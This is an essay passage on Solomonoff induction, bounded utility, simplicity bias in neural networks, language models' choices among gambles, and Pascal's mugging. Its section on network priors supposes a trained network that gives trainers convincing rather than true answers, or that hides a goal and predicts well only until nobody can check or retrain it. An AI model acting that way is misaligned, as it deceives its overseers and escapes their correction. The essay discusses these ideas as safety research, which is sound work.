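For example, suppose one agent thinks a stream of bits is equally likely to be coin flips or the binary digits of pi. A second agent's approximation leaves out pi, so it expects coin flips. If the stream is pi, the first agent is 99.9999 percent sure of this after 20 bits, while the second still gives the next bit an even chance of being 1. More data makes the disagreement worse. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever one prior rules out something that another allows, the more permissive prior must give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

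If we accepted only approximations that rule out the same sequences, they would share an assumption about the world beyond its being computable. The Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Sterkenburg explains why it doesn't help for an agent to claim instead that its real beliefs are the Solomonoff prior and that it uses the approximation only as a tool for calculating. The agent has to make a prediction at some point, so it needs a rule for when to stop calculating. A machine can only follow a rule that a program can follow, and with any such rule the agent's predictions are those of a computable predictor, which is not universal.

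How much this matters depends on what is in the blind spots. The sequence that defeats a given predictor contradicts every one of its forecasts. Such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, but an opponent with a copy of the agent's software could easily produce it.

### Limiting length and running time

In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq works out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds when the programs are limited. His predictor gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length and stops any that exceed a limit on memory or running time. It still favours simple programs, for the counting reason given in the opening section.

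Let $L$ stand for a predictor's total expected loss in bits. For every program $q$ that stays within the limits,

$$L_{\text{cut-off}}\ \le\ L_q+K(q)$$

The cut-off predictor does almost as well as the best program it is allowed to run, but that program may not be the true one. Suppose the data come from a slow process that takes 300 bits to describe. The fastest good approximation takes 500 bits and loses an extra 0.1 bits per observation. Over 10,000 observations, a predictor using the unlimited prior loses at most 300 bits more than one that knows the true process, while the cut-off predictor could lose 1,500 more. That 1,500 grows by 0.1 bits with each further observation, while the 300-bit limit stays fixed.

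Changing the universal machine also has a larger effect when memory and time are limited. The new machine needs extra memory and time to simulate the old one, so a predictor that barely fits within the limits on one machine may exceed them on another.

A strict time limit would usually rule out the hypothesis that describes our own universe. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a defender of the cut-off accepts this, noting that most sciences outside particle physics rely on approximations that take little compute. Another commenter replies that if hypotheses no longer have to describe reality, we have less reason to trust them in new situations.

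The error bound that the defender appeals to can't exclude programs that have their own goals. A program that predicts perfectly except at one crucial moment, when it gives the truth a probability of 0.1 percent, loses only about 10 bits in total. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound rules such programs out. The bound also assumes that programs can only output predictions, but on a physical computer they might interfere with the hardware.

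### Keeping the sums finite by design

A designer can make sure that expected utilities converge by limiting what the agent counts, but each way of doing this biases its decisions.

One way to avoid these problems is to limit utility itself. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes that an agent with bounded utility can't give each additional happy life the same value no matter how many others there are. A simple cap on rewards is cruder, because an agent that counts every reward above 1 as 1 will choose a certain reward of 1 over a 99 percent chance of 1,000.

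Discounting makes the agent neglect the distant future. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, a point received after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004 points now, so the agent would accept losing 23,000 points at that step to gain one point today. Discounting also fails to make the sum converge if rewards can grow faster than the discount reduces them, for example by 2 percent per step.

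An agent with a finite horizon ignores everything beyond it. If it always looks 100 steps ahead, it will never give up one point now to gain 1,000 points 101 steps later, however often it gets the chance.

Computer arithmetic imposes a cap even if the designer doesn't choose one. The usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers can't represent finite numbers above about $1.8\times10^{308}$. It records larger results as infinity and treats infinity minus infinity as "not a number". A machine using this format to subtract one googolplex of lives from another would get no usable answer.

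A low enough limit on utility protects the agent from the mugger by making it ignore most of the value of the promised reward, whether or not the offer is genuine. Discounting and a finite horizon don't protect the agent if the mugger promises a vast reward soon enough.

### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

Most modern AI systems use neural networks instead of listing programs. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. If we choose the weights at random, the network will compute some functions much more often than others. We can treat these frequencies as a prior, even though nobody writes one down.

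*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that this prior favours simple functions. The evidence comes from drawing random weights for networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs and recording which functions they compute. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so researchers use a stand-in such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how well a standard method compresses the list of outputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that the probability of a function falls exponentially as this complexity rises, across a wide range of methods for choosing the initial weights.

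A perceptron, one of the simplest networks, shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose it has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, ways to assign an output to each. If all these functions were equally likely, the one that always outputs 0 would almost never appear. But the perceptron computes that function whenever all seven weights are negative, which happens one time in 128 if each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative.

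The general theory is less complete than this example. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the theory shows only that if a network strongly favours some functions, they will be simple. The theory doesn't explain why networks favour any functions.

#### From random weights to trained networks

These experiments describe networks before training. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* suggests that training might roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Many different programs compute the same simple function, and so do many settings of a network's weights. A simple function therefore takes up more of the space that training searches than a complex one does.

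*Proof idea* (2025) conjectures that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, is equivalent to Solomonoff induction with a cut-off. *From SLT to AIT* proves part of what this would require. Suppose the learner starts with equal weight on every setting in a region of volume $V$, and let $V_\varepsilon$ be the volume of the settings whose predictions always stay within $\varepsilon$ bits of those of a good setting $w$. After $n$ observations,

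$$L_{\text{network}}\ \le\ L_w+n\varepsilon+\log_2\frac{V}{V_\varepsilon}$$

The last term replaces program length. If one part in $2^{1000}$ of the region comes within 0.01 bits per observation of the good setting, then over 10,000 observations the learner's total loss is at most 1,100 bits more than that setting's. The bound still holds when new data look nothing like the old, which is often when people most want to know how a network will behave.

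To prove the equivalence, Bushnaq would need to show that programs can imitate networks with little overhead and that networks can do the same for programs. He expects the first claim to be roughly right and the second to be false for networks in general. The second might still hold for some designs, but when he tried to prove it for transformers that write out their reasoning, it was harder than he expected.

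*some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* raises a more basic objection, that training is not Bayesian learning. Bayes' rule reweights all settings at once. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from one setting and changes it in small steps, so it may never reach a simple function that occupies a huge volume elsewhere.

#### Solomonoff induction and singular integrals

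*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, September 2026) related the Solomonoff prior to Bayesian learning with continuous parameters. An earlier comment on *Proof idea* explained that the classical calculation doesn't cover neural networks because many settings of their weights give the same predictions.

Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that imitates a given Bayesian model for any amount of data. The program chooses the model's parameters at random, a little more precisely at each step, and generates the next observation from its current choice. By step $t$, the choice is precise enough that the log probability of that observation is off by at most $1/t^2$. These errors sum to at most $\pi^2/6$ over an infinite future, so the program's probability for any data is always within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}$, or about 5.2, of the model's. If the program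 is $\ell$ bits long, then by dominance

$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-\ell}\,e^{-\pi^2/6}\,Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the probability that the Bayesian model gives the data $x$.

For independent observations from one source, they also show that the Solomonoff prior's loss after $n$ observations exceeds that of the model's best parameters by at most about $\lambda\ln n$, plus smaller terms. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ acts as an effective count of parameters. In a well-behaved model with 100 parameters, $\lambda$ is 50, so $\lambda\ln n$ is about 691 after a million observations. If many parameter settings were equivalent and $\lambda$ were only 5, it would be about 69.

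The proof requires the parameters to lie in a bounded region and every outcome to have at least some fixed positive probability. Its main limitation is that it shows only that the Solomonoff prior predicts nearly as well as a Bayesian network, not that networks predict nearly as well as the Solomonoff prior or share its faults. The Solomonoff prior also predicts nearly as well as every other computable model the proof covers, including very bad ones.

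*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) takes a different approach, based on the overall size of a network's weights. Training often penalizes large weights, so a link between small weights and short programs would be another reason to expect networks to favour simplicity.

Sterkenburg doubts that such results would explain why networks predict well. The proof that Solomonoff's predictor succeeds relies on dominance, not simplicity. We can also define the same family of priors by feeding the universal machine random bits that don't come from a fair coin, and then a program's weight doesn't depend only on its length. So even if networks do favour simple functions, Solomonoff's theory may not explain why that helps.

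### Is a network's prior a safety problem?

Christiano, who proposed the malign-prior argument, thinks that training a network in the usual way relies on the wrong prior and that this is a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that "prior" here means the network's inductive biases, which make it more likely to learn some functions than others.

Suppose people train a network to answer questions but can check only some of the answers. One possible network gives true answers, and another gives whatever answers its trainers would find most convincing. Both do equally well on the questions people can check. Christiano argues that the second may be simpler, because it only has to deal with what people can verify. If it were 20 bits simpler, a Bayesian learner would favour it by about a million to one, and no amount of checked data would change those odds.

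A network might also have some unrelated goal and predict well only because doing so serves that goal. It could then stop predicting well once nobody could check its answers or retrain it. This is similar to the malign-prior argument, but it doesn't need a simulated universe.

Christiano's proposed remedy is to use people's judgement of what is plausible in place of the network's biases. Let $Z$ be a body of background knowledge that people can read. The designers search for the $Z$ that maximizes

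$$\log P_{\text{human}}(Z)+\sum_i\log P_{\text{human}}(y_i\mid x_i,Z)$$

The first term measures how plausible people find $Z$, and the second measures how well they could predict the known answers $y_i$ using it. If every husky in a set of training photographs is standing on snow, a network might learn to look for snow. But a person comparing a written rule about snow with one about ears and fur would find the second more plausible. People would then use the best $Z$ to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network trained to imitate their labels would label the rest.

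No one has made this work for hard problems. The researcher Beth Barnes said in an interview that nobody had a version in mind that seemed likely to work. To match an ordinary network, $Z$ may have to contain everything the network knows. Christiano later came to think that $Z$ would have to reflect the network's structure. If so, finding $Z$ may be as hard as learning to interpret the network.

The argument is somewhat weaker for networks than for the Solomonoff prior. A program in the Solomonoff prior can run for billions of years before it answers, but a network performs a limited number of operations, so it can't run a long simulation of a civilization. We also don't know whether training finds functions in proportion to the space they occupy. The remaining worry is that a goal-directed network might be one of the easiest ways to fit the training data. That is plausible, but we need experiments,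 rather than theorems about the Solomonoff prior, to find out whether it is true.

### How do language models choose among gambles?

When asked about gambles, language models don't behave like agents with unbounded utility. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. At the more random of two settings, 26 named a finite amount, with a median of \$10. At the less random setting, 25 did, with a median of \$20. When the researchers asked the models to calculate the expected value first, 23 of the 28 still made finite bids.

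Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses. This makes the game strictly worse, because a player who gets 20 tails wins \$$2^{20}$ and can't win more. Its expected value is exactly \$21, and 25 or 26 of the models, depending on the setting, now bid in line with that, usually offering \$21. At the more random setting, at least half the models had bid \$10 or less for the original game, so at least a dozen offered more for the worse game.

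This suggests that the low bids don't come from a stable attitude to risk. The models may have learned that sensible answers to this famous puzzle are small numbers, and switched to calculating when the sum had a definite answer. But the questions were hypothetical and most of the models had their reasoning mode turned off, so the results may not carry over to agents that spend real money.

For ordinary gambles, many models stay close to expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure amount:

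| Model | Gamble has higher expected value | Equal | Gamble has lower expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 27.8% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 38.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 26.4% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 38.1% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 56.6% | 53.6% |

All the models except the oldest, GPT-4o mini, usually avoided the gamble when the expected values were equal. The wording of a choice can also affect what a model chooses. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found support in language models for prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, but the effect of framing varied between scenarios. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with people and found that the models fell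 into two groups, reasoning models and conversational ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) fitted a utility function to each model's choices and found that every model was averse to risk. For most models, the degree of aversion was roughly constant except after larger losses. An agent with constant risk aversion $a$ has the utility function $-e^{-aw}$ for an amount $w$, which has an upper limit but no lower one. If $a$ were 0.1 per dollar, the agent would pay at most \$4.35 for the St Petersburg game. But a large enough threat could make it give up anything, because its possible losses of utility have no limit. This is weak evidence about how real models would behave, since the experiments involved small amounts and none tested a threat like the mugger's.

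### How do people treat tiny chances of vast outcomes?

In experiments that Huang and colleagues cite, people also bid low in the St Petersburg game, close to the smallest prizes. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) notes that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight in other decisions. That should make the rare large prizes more attractive, so the low bids are slightly puzzling.

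One explanation is that people judge the game by its median prize, which is between \$2 and \$4. Improbable prizes don't affect the median, however large they are. Judging every decision by its median outcome would be a terrible rule, because an agent that followed it would ignore a 49 percent chance of disaster.

Charitable giving raises the same problem with higher stakes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, some have debated whether work on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that it can be, even if the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)", is high.

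The probability that matters to a donor is the chance that the donation makes a difference. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people is 20 percent, and a donation lowers it by one in a billion. The donation saves eight lives in expectation, but it almost certainly changes nothing. This would also be true if the risk were 2 or 80 percent.

The opposing view is that only a few people in AI companies and governments make the key decisions, and others in the field can reach those people. If so, one person's chance of making a difference would be far larger than one in a billion. Better evidence about how those decisions get made could narrow this factual disagreement.

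Even if the chance really is one in a billion, a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't clearly imply that the donor should keep the money. Like the vote in Tarsney's example, the donation slightly changes the probability of an outcome that isn't itself improbable.
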